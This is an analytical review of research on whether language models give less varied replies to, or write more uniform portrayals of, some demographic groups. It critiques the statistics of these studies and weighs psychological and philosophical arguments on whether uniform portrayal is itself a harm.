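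Other properties can also compensate for low variety. In Veldanda (2026), *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, five models explained decisions about job applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants. Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men and gave more separate reasons. Because length lowers the type-token ratio, a researcher using only that ratio might conclude that the explanations about women were poorer. Explanations about Muslims were shorter than those about Christians and gave fewer reasons. The groups here are the people each explanation describes, who may not be its readers, but the same trade-off can occur in replies to users.

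### Real prompts and real users

Eloundou and colleagues' OpenAI study of fairness towards users used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers. GPT-4o graded replies from the smaller GPT-4o mini on nine criteria. One was engagement, which comes close to measuring the boredom predicted in the 2019 argument.

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between names. This does not contradict the results on dialect, because changing a name leaves the request itself unchanged. They acknowledge that varying names misses differences in writing style and topic. They also tested only the first message of each chat, since a different first reply could change what the user writes next. GPT-4o, which graded the replies, agreed closely with people about harmful gender stereotypes (correlation 0.86) but only moderately about which of two replies used simpler language (0.48).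 They did not ask users whether the replies had helped, so they could not determine the real-world effects of any differences.

Studies that ask users to rate a chatbot rarely measure how varied its replies are. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a chatbot that screens people for depression. Users rated how it handled sensitive topics, how comfortable they felt, how helpful its recommendations were and how clear its voice was. None of the four ratings differed significantly by age or gender. This is mildly reassuring about HopeBot, but the study has no diversity score for each group, so it cannot show whether variety affects how users rate the service.

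Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of service. In *Mind the Style* (2026), neither a person's gender nor their success at the task significantly predicted their satisfaction with a chatbot. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to succeed. A study that relied on satisfaction ratings alone could therefore miss a group that the chatbot served poorly.

A limited search found no study that tests the service argument directly by linking reply diversity to user satisfaction separately for each demographic group. Zhan and colleagues come closest, but they do not divide their 69 conversations by group.

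### When a gap is useful evidence

A diversity gap is most useful as a warning in tasks with many good answers, such as brainstorming, casual conversation and emotional support. In these tasks, a lower score for one group is a reason to check for replies that ignore what people said or keep offering the same help. For questions with one right answer, the studies of dialect suggest that the group with more varied answers is more likely to be getting worse service.

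The pool of replies should also match something users experience. If the complaint is that people repeatedly see the same suggestions, the researcher should pool replies within each person's conversations. If the complaint is that the system ignores differences between people, pooling across users makes sense, but the researcher must also check that the more varied replies better fit the messages they answer.

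A claim about worse content then needs a comparison of content. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, propose a method called FiSCo, which splits replies into separate claims and checks how many claims in each reply the other supports. Suppose one reply to a request for career advice makes four claims and another makes six. If the second supports three claims in the first, and the first supports four in the second, their similarity is 7/10, or 0.7. FiSCo compares the average similarity between groups with the average similarity within groups:

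FiSCo = (mean_between − mean_within) / √(s_b²/N_b + s_w²/N_w),

where s_b and s_w are the standard deviations of the similarities and N_b and N_w are the numbers of pairs. A clearly negative score means that replies to different groups are less alike than replies to the same group.

The comparison within groups matters because language models often answer the same request differently anyway. Veldanda did not make this comparison. He took the absolute difference between two explanations on each measure, including the type-token ratio, and tested whether the typical difference was above zero. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so almost any change in the text counts towards a significant result, even if the changes favour each group equally often. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much of the difference is unrelated to group membership.

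FiSCo's t-test can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is, because it assumes that the pairs of replies being compared are independent. With ten replies per group, the 100 pairs between groups and the 90 within them all come from the same 20 replies. A permutation test, which shuffles the replies between groups, would be safer. FiSCo also combines the similarities within both groups into one average. Researchers interested in diversity should report a separate average for each group, so that readers can see which group's replies were more alike.

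Even a clear difference in content does not show which group got worse service. Showing that requires a direct measure of service for each group, suited to the task: accuracy and refusals for factual questions, completed purchases or correct product information for a shopping assistant, and users' own ratings and return visits for a companion. If those measures are equal across groups and precise enough to detect a meaningful loss, a diversity gap is weak evidence of worse service. If they show better service for the group with more varied replies, the diversity gap may help explain the difference in service.

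To test whether less varied replies mean worse service, researchers could randomly assign people in each group to a more varied or a less varied version of the same chatbot, keep the two versions equally accurate, and record whether each person got what they came for. If variety had the same effect in both groups, the results would give some idea of how much worse a given gap in variety makes the service for the group that gets less varied replies. If variety helped one group more than the other, even equally varied replies would not mean equally good service.

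## Whether models describe some groups more uniformly

A chatbot can also write uniform text about people who never use it. Homogeneity bias is a model's tendency to write texts about some groups that are more alike than its texts about others. It can appear when a model describes a group, such as in stories about Asian women, or when it imitates a member of a group, such as by answering questions as if it were an Asian woman.

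In social psychology experiments, people judged members of other groups to be more alike than members of their own. Later experiments suggested that power matters too, because members of subordinate groups often saw their own group as the more uniform one. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) review this research in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* and test whether ChatGPT's texts also portray subordinate groups as more uniform.

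### 52,000 short texts

Researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They requested 13 formats, including a biography, a social media profile, a funny story and a horror story. The model wrote 500 texts for each group in each format, or 52,000 in all. The texts averaged 26.6 words, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so length probably matters much less here than in studies of chatbot replies.

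The researchers used the language model BERT to turn each text into an embedding, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written for the same prompt. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were on average 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about White Americans were. Texts about women were 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men were.

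With a gap of 0.33, the similarity scores for the two groups still overlap a lot. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans around 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For women and men, the figure is about 51 per cent.

The repeated group labels do not explain the gaps. When Lee and colleagues deleted all words for race and gender before comparing the texts, the race gaps stayed almost the same, at 0.34, 0.28 and 0.18, and the gender gap rose to 0.073.

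### Stories of hardship

The texts about minorities might be alike because they share a topic. Lee and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together, to sort the texts into 15 topics. Two of the topics concerned hardship and adversity, and one or the other was the main topic of 41.9 per cent of the texts about African Americans, 26.2 per cent for Asian Americans, 18.7 per cent for Hispanic Americans and 3.6 per cent for White Americans.

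To find out how much this mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with an added instruction not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. The gaps for African and Asian Americans fell to 0.15 and 0.16, about half their original size, but the gap for Hispanic Americans rose to 0.30. In another experiment, they asked for stories about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one. Texts about each of the three minorities were again more alike than texts about White Americans. The same was true among the original texts about hardship. Shared hardship stories therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

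Lee and colleagues had not expected the texts about White Americans to be the least varied in the topic model. The five most common topics for each group covered 70 per cent of the texts about White Americans, 68 per cent for African Americans, 57 per cent for Asian Americans and 54 per cent for Hispanic Americans. The researchers take this as further evidence that topics don't explain the bias. The texts about White Americans were the most varied when compared by similarity, so which group is described more uniformly depends on the measure.

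### Thirteen million pairs

The study's standard errors are far too small because the main analysis treats nearly 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations. A set of 500 texts yields 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, but each text belongs to 499 of them, so one unusual story lowers 499 similarity scores.

The size of the error can be worked out. Suppose the similarity of texts i and j is

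s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij,

where μ is the average, a_i and a_j reflect how typical each text is, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If the a terms account for a share ρ of the variance in similarity, the true standard error of the average over n texts is

√(1 + ρ(n − 2))

times the one that treats pairs as independent. With n = 500, that is about 12 if ρ is 0.3, and about 22 in the worst case, when ρ is 1.

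The race gaps remain clearly different from zero after this correction. The gap between African and White Americans was 509 reported standard errors from zero, and would still be about 23 away in the worst case. The overall gender gap drops from 79 standard errors to about 3.5. The separate gender gaps among African and Asian Americans were 11 and 15 reported standard errors from zero, but after the correction they could easily be due to chance.

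The analysis lets average similarity differ between formats but assumes that the gap between groups is the same in all of them. If the gap is actually wide in horror stories and absent in biographies, any conclusion about prompts in general is based on a sample of 13 formats, and adding more texts in those formats would not remove the uncertainty.

### A gender gap that depends on the encoder

The result also depends on the encoder, the program that produces the embeddings. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six alternatives. The race gaps kept their direction every time, ranging from 0.33 to 0.49 for African Americans, 0.31 to 0.41 for Asian Americans and 0.18 to 0.44 for Hispanic Americans. The gender gaps were less stable. The table gives them for four of the seven encoder settings. A positive number means texts about women were more alike than texts about men.

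| | BERT | RoBERTa | all-mpnet | all-MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| Asian American | 0.013 | 0.096 | 0.005 | −0.036 |
| Hispanic American | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| White American | 0.000 | 0.11 | 0.004 | −0.040 |

For White and Asian Americans, texts about women are more uniform than texts about men, less uniform or no different, depending on which of the four encoders is used. The gender gap is large with all four encoders only for Hispanic Americans. The evidence that ChatGPT portrayed women in general as more alike therefore comes mostly from its texts about Hispanic women.

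### Saying "White" out loud

English speakers rarely write "White American man" when they mean an ordinary man, so the phrase is strange in a prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their estimates too low. They think naming the group confines the model to the narrow range of text that mentions whiteness, yet the model's texts about White Americans were still the most varied.

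Their examples support the first half of that argument. Of the twenty randomly selected stories they print about a White American man, seven mention his privilege, and many of the others have him learn empathy or embrace diversity. Few stories about men in general would do so. The second half is less certain, because a model can still favor one group when the prompt omits the label. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse whose gender the prompt did not state, and it usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story began by marking the nurse as male, more of the couples were same-sex. Removing "White" and "man" from a prompt would thus change who the stories are about, as well as how varied they are.

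Explicit labels may also exaggerate differences between groups. In experiments with users' identities, Tonneau and colleagues found that answers for Black and white users were almost identical when a name signalled race (a correlation of 0.99) but less similar when the prompt stated race outright (0.89). Most studies of homogeneity bias state race outright.

### Similar stories, similar uncertainty

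Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models using prompts about Black and White men and women. They wrote 200 templates for 30-word stories, about events such as facing a moral dilemma or a power outage, and filled in each template with each of the four groups. They measured how similar the stories were and how uncertain the model was about each next token, calculating uncertainty as the entropy of the twenty most likely candidates.

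The table gives the differences in each, with positive numbers where similarity or entropy was higher for Black people or for women. Similarity is the plain cosine, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The entropy figures compare Black men and White women, separately, with White men. Asterisks mark the only two statistically significant entropy differences.

| Model | Similarity, race | Similarity, gender | Entropy, race | Entropy, gender |
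|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.028 | 0.040 | −0.019 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.042 | 0.025 | −0.010* | 0.002 |
| Chocolatine-Fusion-14B | −0.010 | 0.044 | 0.045* | 0.018 |
| phi-4 | 0.028 | −0.008 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Five of the six models wrote more uniform stories about Black people, and five wrote more uniform stories about women. The standard errors have the same flaw as before, since they treat the 19,900 pairs from each group's 200 stories as if they were independent. In the worst case, they are about 14 times too small. In that case, the two reversed results and the race gap for GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance, but the other nine gaps would remain.

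The gender gaps exceed the race gaps in all three GPT models. This is surprising because in the 2024 study, which used the same encoder, the gap between African and White Americans was more than five times the gender gap. Both the models and the prompts had changed, so we can't tell which caused the reversal.

Entropy, by contrast, hardly differed between groups. No model showed a significant difference by gender, and the two significant race differences were in opposite directions. Lee and Jeon conclude that uncertainty about the next token does not explain the bias, which would help explain why raising the temperature did not remove it.

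The first version of Lee and Jeon's paper, from January 2025, was titled *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Token Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, which suggests the opposite conclusion to their May revision. Dhingra cites Lee and Jeon for the claim that text about minorities is more deterministic, which the revised results do not support. Dhingra apparently relied on the January version.

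A model can be equally uncertain about its next word for two groups and still write more uniform stories about one of them, because entropy doesn't measure how much each word would change the story. Suppose every story about group A is about a family recipe, and the only uncertain word is the dish, with four equally likely options. In the stories about group B, the only uncertain word is the main event, which is equally likely to be a burglary, a wedding, a flood or a duel. The entropy at that word is two bits for both groups, but the stories about A are much more alike than the stories about B.

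Another reason is that the study had only one story per template for each group, so the similarity scores compare replies to different prompts. Entropy reflects how much the reply to one prompt would vary if the model wrote it again. A model with no randomness would have zero entropy for every group, even if it turned every template, including the moral dilemma and the power outage, into a story of heritage and resilience for one group and wrote 200 unrelated stories for another.

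Averaging entropy over all tokens may also hide a real difference. If a single word determines a story's theme, halving the number of equally likely themes removes one bit of entropy at that word. The stories are about 40 tokens long, so the average falls by only about 0.025 bits, little more than twice the study's typical standard error.

### Single words instead of stories

Encoders learn from much the same text as the models they are used to study, so they may have the same biases. An encoder that has seen few texts about Hispanic women might place all such texts close together, even if a human reader would find them quite different. Agreement among seven encoder settings is only partly reassuring, because all seven could share this fault.

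Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided encoders altogether. They had GPT-4 complete prompts about members of different groups with a single word or expression, using 18 situation cues, which are concrete features of a person's surroundings. They then computed the probability of differentiation, the chance that two randomly chosen completions differ:

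PD = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of completion i. If eight of ten completions are "church" and two are "home", PD is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. If all ten are different, it is 0.9.

Across five studies, the bias varied greatly with the cue and the wording of the prompt, and even minor, arbitrary changes altered it. Lee and Lai suggest that earlier results may reflect bias in the encoders rather than in the language models.

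That is possible, but their test changed two things at once. It removed the encoder and replaced stories with single words. A model could offer equally varied single words for two groups and still tell the same kind of story about one of them. A more direct check would be to take one set of stories, swap only the group words, as with parallel context pairs, and compute the similarities again. Both groups would then have the same plots, so any remaining gap would come from the encoder. Human judgments of how alike the stories are would also help.

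The finding about prompts is harder to dismiss. It is consistent with the rise in the Hispanic gap when Lee and colleagues ruled out hardship, and with the larger gender gap in the newer study. One prompt, or even 13, is not enough to show how a model describes a group in general.

### How varied real people are

A similarity score also has no natural zero. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that many language models give much the same answers, and found that shared language, topic, length and chat style account for much of the similarity between answers to one prompt. It proposes comparing scores with the similarity of answers that meet the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The twenty stories about a White American man illustrate the problem. Their similarities in BERT's embeddings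 ranged only from 0.81 to 0.91, even though one pair consisted of a story about a man watching the sunset and another about a man travelling the world.

Comparing groups with each other avoids part of this difficulty, but it cannot show how varied the texts should be. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language models with 3,200 human participants. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the role of 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. One question was "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Each model gave 100 answers per identity and question.

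The models' answers were less varied than people's by nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote that others ignore their pronouns. Human participants gave a more nuanced picture, and one said that either "he" or "they" was fine. The researchers also sorted the answers to each question into five categories, based for example on how hard the answer makes life seem, and answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. This comparison is a little uneven, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'.

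This is good evidence that the models flattened people, but not of a gap between groups, because they flattened White men as well as Black women. Finding homogeneity bias in such data would require comparing how much variety each group lost. For example, if people in group A scored 0.6 on a measure of variety and people in group B scored 0.5, a model that scored 0.4 for both would be equally varied about each group but would have flattened A more. None of the similarity studies by Lee and his co-authors compares the models' texts with what people write about the same groups, so the gaps they found could in principle reflect real differences in how people write.

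Penn State researchers report a similar comparison with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked more than 1,500 AI personas and real people of similar backgrounds questions such as "What are your most defining traits or qualities?" The personas used stereotypical language about minorities more often than the people did.

### Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas

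Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared imitated groups. They had five open models describe themselves and write social media profiles as members of 15 groups, formed from five ethnic categories and three genders, with 100 responses to each prompt. They measured response diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of responses for the same group and type of prompt.

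Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were the least varied, and those by male personas were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than the other ethnic groups. The published comparison rescales each model's scores so that its lowest group gets 0 and its highest gets 1. This shows the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps, since lowest and highest scores of 0.200 and 0.201 would become 0 and 1.

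The researchers also listed words that were significantly more common for one group than for a White or male reference group. These included "resilience" and "ancestors" for Black women, "hospitality" and "faith" for Middle Eastern men, and "gender" or "identity" for nonbinary people of every ethnicity. The list for Hispanic women included "vibrant". *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, also gives this word as typical of how GPT-4 described Latina women in a 2023 study. White personas had clichés too, such as "yoga" for women and "beer" for men. Such lists show what the uniformity consists of better than an average distance does.

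Although every prompt was in English, some models responded in another language, far more often for Hispanic personas than for any other. When prompted to think of a persona explicitly described as Hispanic, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. Mixing English and Spanish might make a set of responses seem more varied than its content is. The encoder was multilingual, which should limit this effect but may not remove it.

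The wording of the prompt again made a large difference. Using a name and title, such as "Ms. Hernandez", or presenting the identity as answers in an interview generally produced more varied descriptions than saying "a Hispanic woman". Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest models, gave the least varied descriptions, while the much smaller OLMo-2-7B gave some of the most varied, so better models will not necessarily describe groups in more varied ways.

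It is unclear whether the pattern holds for the models of 2026, because the newest model in these comparisons is GPT-4.1. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in text by recent models and had 247 people judge which associations were harmful. Every model produced some harmful associations, which makes it less likely that the problem has gone away. But a model can attach a stereotype to every group and still write equally varied stories about all of them, so a study of stereotypes can't show whether homogeneity bias persists.

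### Possible causes

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative because outsiders have little access to the training data. The data may contain more text about some groups, giving the model a wider range of examples. Alternatively, the data may describe subordinate groups through a few stereotyped traits, in which case more text of the same kind would not help.

The first explanation needs refining. If "White American man" is a rare phrase, as the researchers say, then a count of labelled examples would predict uniform stories about White men. For the explanation to hold, the model would have to draw on the much larger body of text in which characters are White but their race isn't mentioned.

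Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely state their own identity when writing online, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. When the models described what it is like to belong to a group, they resembled outsiders' imitations more than insiders' accounts in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The highest count was for White people, at 23 of 24, which Wang and colleagues explain by noting that White people seldom mention their race, so others write much of the text that does. Text written by outsiders may therefore distort how a model portrays a group, even one that is not marginalised.

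They also blame training itself, which they say rewards the likelier answer and so discourages a range of answers. As stated, this is not quite right. Suppose 70 per cent of women answer a question one way and 30 per cent another. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its average training loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7, not at p = 1. A model that learned perfectly would reproduce the variety in its data. Variety must be lost elsewhere, for instance because the model learns imperfectly or because post-training favours certain answers. Post-training aimed at safe and polite answers is not the whole explanation, since one of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, learned from examples with the moralising removed and was still flatter than people.

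A general loss of variety could also widen an existing gap between groups. Suppose three themes make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the text about one group, and 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the text about another. Two random texts share a theme 54 per cent of the time for the first group and about 35 per cent for the second. If a model favours common themes by squaring each share and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent, these figures rise to 83 and 37 per cent. The same rule applies to both groups, but the group with one dominant theme loses far more variety. Rios-Sialer describes such a process in general terms, in which the data has gaps and the model then amplifies the dominant patterns.

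Lee and colleagues suggest training two otherwise identical models, one on text balanced by race or gender, and comparing the stories they write. If the balanced model wrote equally varied stories about every group, the amount of text would be the likely cause of the gap in variety. If the gap remained, the content of the text would be a more likely cause.

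## Whether uniform portrayal is itself a harm

A model that writes more uniform stories about one group than about another might harm the first group in two separate ways. The causal claim is that uniform portrayal leads readers to stereotype the group or discriminate against it. Experiments on readers could refute this claim. The constitutive claim is that uniform portrayal wrongs the group whatever readers do. Such experiments could not refute this claim because it rests on a moral argument.

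### What seeing a group as uniform does to people

The out-group homogeneity effect is the tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own. Members of subordinate groups often see their own group as the more uniform one too, so uniform stories about such a group would match an impression that many readers already have. That alone does not show that the impression is harmful.

Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011), in *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, tested the claim in their title. Perceived variability is the degree to which someone thinks a group's members differ from each other. More than 200 studies had dealt with it, but most examined its causes and few examined its effects. Brauer and Er-rafiy expected people to find it hard to dislike a whole group whose members seemed very different from each other, much as it is harder to dislike European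 food than red meat.

They tested prejudice and discrimination but not stereotyping, because they consider its link with perceived variability almost true by definition. They compare a stereotype to a significant t-test, which in symbols is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages a person has in mind for two groups on some trait, s₁ and s₂ are the spreads, and n is the size of each group. Someone who thinks one group is more talkative than another, and then comes to see both as more varied, ends up with a lower t even though the averages haven't moved.

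But uniform portrayal is less closely linked to stereotyping if a stereotype is just the difference between group averages. *Inducing perceived group variability triggers the incorporation of counter-stereotypic information* (Santos, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which exposing people to traits that contradicted a stereotype made the group seem more varied but no less stereotypical.

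### Four experiments

In each of Brauer and Er-rafiy's experiments, French students saw an ethnic group portrayed as varied, and a comparison group of students did not.

In the travel-journal experiment, students marked spelling errors in an account of a trip to Morocco. One version described "the Moroccans" as a single group that talks loudly and drinks mint tea. The other described farmers, working women and older people separately. Other students had rated both versions as equally favourable. Two weeks later, the readers filled in a questionnaire on prejudice.

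In the questionnaire experiment, groups of three women read answers supposedly given by three Chinese students in the next room. The answers to each question had the same average in both conditions, but were close together in one (such as 1, 2 and 3) and far apart in the other (−4, 3 and 7). The women then divided scarce equipment and an imaginary €100 between the two groups.

In the poster experiment, students sat in a waiting room with a poster of twelve Arab people of different ages and occupations, or one promoting fruit and vegetables. Afterwards, a woman of Arab appearance dropped a bag in front of them. In the hiring experiment, two groups of students wrote sentences about photographs of Arab people. One group had to begin their sentences with "They are all", the other with "Whereas some individuals". A control group wrote nothing. All the students then judged four job applicants,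 the best of whom had either a French or an Arab name.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Uniform portrayal or control | Varied portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel journal | 63 | Prejudice, from 1 to 28 | 12.95 | 9.23 |
| Questionnaire | 105 | Favouring one's own group, standardised | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Poster | 43 | Helped the woman | 59% | 90% |
| Hiring | 65 | Invited the Arab applicant to interview | 64% (67% in the control group) | 96% |

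The hiring figures cover only the students who saw the Arab name. When the same applicant had a French name, 95 or 96 per cent of students invited him in every condition, so thinking about differences between Arab people eliminated the discrimination.

The hiring experiment also produced the result that fits the causal claim least well. Students who wrote about what Arab people have in common treated the Arab applicant no worse than students who wrote nothing did. The two groups also rated Arabs as about equally varied, at 13.6 and 13.5 on a 28-point scale, compared with 19.6 among students who wrote about differences. Brauer and Er-rafiy suggest that the students already saw Arabs as uniform, so thinking about similarities changed nothing. The poster experiment had no uniform portrayal, and the other two had no neutral control. The four experiments therefore show that stressing a group's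 variety can reduce prejudice, but not that portraying it as uniform increases prejudice. Uniform stories might still do harm by displacing more varied ones that people would otherwise have read.

The studies are also small. If one more student in the poster group had walked past the dropped bag, the difference would no longer have been significant on the same test. In the travel-journal experiment, the researchers gave each whole class one version of the text, and there were only four classes. The students had been placed in those classes at random, so the classes probably started out similar, but a heated discussion in one of them during the fortnight could have looked like an effect of the journal. In the questionnaire experiment, the researchers removed one outlying group, which strengthened the results. They found no effect on how interested the women were in meeting or working with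 the Chinese students.

Other evidence is mixed. In their review *Increasing Perceived Variability Reduces Prejudice and Discrimination*, Er-rafiy and Brauer (2012) describe several of their own randomised laboratory and field experiments. A systematic review, *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, found that one of four studies that tried to change automatic associations was effective. That study appears to be the 2011 hiring experiment, so it adds no independent support.

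Hsieh, Faulkner and Wickes tested the method on video in *Perceived Variability as a Video-Media Prejudice Reduction Intervention*. They report weak correlations, which were markedly lower in an online trial with more statistical power. They conclude that the method may have limited potential for large-scale use. Brauer and Er-rafiy also discuss a 2009 study in which drawing attention to the boundary between two groups made the other group seem more uniform by comparison, but did not increase bias against it.

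### From a travel journal to a chatbot

The travel journal is the closest of these to chatbot text. People read it for another purpose, and it still seemed to affect them two weeks later. However, the uniform version contained general statements about Moroccans, whereas a chatbot's story is usually about one person, so a reader would need several stories to see a pattern.

The number of texts a reader would need to see to notice a pattern depends on what the texts share. If readers each saw five randomly chosen ChatGPT texts about African Americans from those that Lee and colleagues analysed, about 35 per cent would see at least three that were mainly about hardship. For texts about White Americans, fewer than one reader in 2,000 would. A shared theme could therefore become obvious quickly. A small difference in average similarity with no recognisable theme would be much harder to notice,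 and it is less clear how it could affect anyone's view of a group.

The effect should also depend on how people already feel about the group. Brauer and Er-rafiy predict that making an admired group, such as firefighters, seem more varied would reduce people's goodwill towards it. If they are right, uniform stories could help a group that readers already like.

A direct test would compare prejudice across three groups of people. The first would read a dozen model-written stories about a minority that are as alike as the model's usual stories about the minority. The second would read a dozen equally favourable stories about the same minority that are as varied as the model's stories about White people. The third would read nothing about the minority, which would show whether uniform stories increase prejudice or merely fail to reduce it.

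### Where theories of representational harm place the harm

The term "representational harm" dates to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues and by Crawford. It distinguishes harms of portrayal from allocative harms, in which people lose jobs, loans or other resources. Corvi and colleagues quote a 2021 definition by Blodgett, which says a system does representational harm if it shows some groups "in a less favorable light than others", demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. This definition does not mention uniformity. If every story about a group has a brilliant surgeon as its hero, nobody appears in a bad light, although one could argue that the stories erase everyone in the group who isn't a surgeon. Corvi and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Blodgett and colleagues to support the complaint that vague definitions leave it unclear what a measurement is meant to capture.

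Corvi and colleagues' own definition of stereotyping comes closer. They say a stereotyping statement presents members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership. Such a statement can be flattering, as with the "model minority" image of Asian Americans. They locate the harm, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, at the moment a system produces the text, though effects on people's beliefs may come later. This position is close to the constitutive claim, but it is hard to see how a text that nobody reads could entrench a hierarchy.

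Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define these harms as changes in people's beliefs, attention or feelings that could lead to harm. They treat behaviour such as discrimination only as evidence of those changes. One of their examples is a person who comes to consider a narrower range of occupations or hobbies. Uniform stories might have this effect on members of the group described, even if no outsider becomes prejudiced. Under this definition, uniform portrayal is a harm only if it changes how people think or feel. Chien and Danks criticise earlier definitions for linking a system's outputs to social problems without explaining how one causes the other.

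The best support for the constitutive claim comes from moral philosophy. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group that people keep believing despite evidence against it. Some stereotypes are worse than others because of what they attribute to the group, but Blum thinks all of them share three faults. They stop people from seeing members of the group as individuals, hide the group's internal variety, and make the group seem more distant from everyone else. He considers these faults bad in themselves, apart from any mistreatment that follows, because they are failures of respect.

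Blum distinguishes two ways a stereotype can hide variety within a group. Someone who thinks of ethnic Chinese people as shrewd may overlook those who are gullible, and may also overlook the group's other traits. Stories that portray a group uniformly could hide variety in either way.

### An argument that does not depend on readers' behaviour

Blum writes about how people regard each other, and it is doubtful that a language model regards anyone in his sense. Applying his view to a model's output takes a longer argument:

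1. A portrayal that makes the members of a group seem interchangeable denies them acknowledgment they are owed.
2. A collection of texts can portray a group in this way even if no single text does.
3. A model's texts about group G are alike in ways that hide important differences between its members.
4. Neither the facts nor the request justifies that likeness.
5. So the collection wrongs group G, even if no reader becomes more prejudiced.

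The argument that uniform portrayal is itself a harm does not depend on comparing groups. If a model portrays the members of every group as equally alike, it wrongs everyone. A difference between groups in measured similarity would show only that the model treats some groups worse than others.

Flattering but identical portraits test the first premise. Suppose every story about an Asian American is about a hard-working student who wins a scholarship. Blum would consider this less bad than always portraying the group as violent, but still bad, because it hides that Asian Americans also go to parties, fall in love and fail exams. He adds that teachers who believe the image may overlook Asian American students who are struggling.

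Purely positive portrayals may not help a group's reputation much either. Stanford SPARQ's research summary, *Seeing Diversity Lessens Discrimination*, reports that they make a group seem more uniform and arouse suspicion. Brauer and colleagues (2012) see little evidence that linking a group with positive ideas improves the attitudes people openly express.

Other philosophers accept less of the first premise. *What is a Stereotype?* argues for a definition under which stereotyping is not always wrong. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, which discusses Blum's view, argues that failing to see people as individuals can explain only part of what is wrong with stereotyping. That explanation fits fiction especially poorly, because an invented student has no individuality for the writer to ignore. The complaint about hiding a group's variety fits better, because the group is real.

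The second premise is harder to defend. Thousands of stories might each show a Black woman overcoming hardship through the strength of her family. Each story may be moving and true to many people's lives, and each reader may see only one. Corvi and colleagues' definition does not obviously apply, because it concerns what a statement does, and none of these stories states or implies that Black women are all alike.

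One reply is that the collection as a whole shapes what the public reads. If 10,000 people each asked for one text and topics came up as often as in Lee and colleagues' data, about 4,190 would read about hardship if the subject were African American, compared with 360 if the subject were White. Chien and Danks similarly argue that a tiny change in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not matter, but the same change across a whole group may. A publisher whose every novel about Italians featured a gangster could not defend its list by saying that each novel was good. A developer is in a similar position because it can examine the whole distribution, even though its users cannot.

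That reply makes the second premise plausible, but it also makes the argument depend on readers again. If a researcher generates the same 10,000 stories for a test and deletes them unread, the model has the same tendency, yet it is hard to say whom the stories have wronged. The constitutive claim is more convincing if it requires that people read the stories but doesn't require that reading them makes anyone more prejudiced.

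The fourth premise fails when a group's circumstances really were less varied in the setting described. No woman could practise law in England in 1900, so accurate stories about legal careers then would give men a wider range of roles than women. Blum does not count well-founded comparisons between groups as stereotypes, and Chien and Danks warn that removing an accurate association can do harm, for example if people are then approved for loans without the support they need. But the law of 1900 justifies uniformity only in the women's legal careers, and not in their personalities, as when every woman in the stories is meek and devoted to her father.

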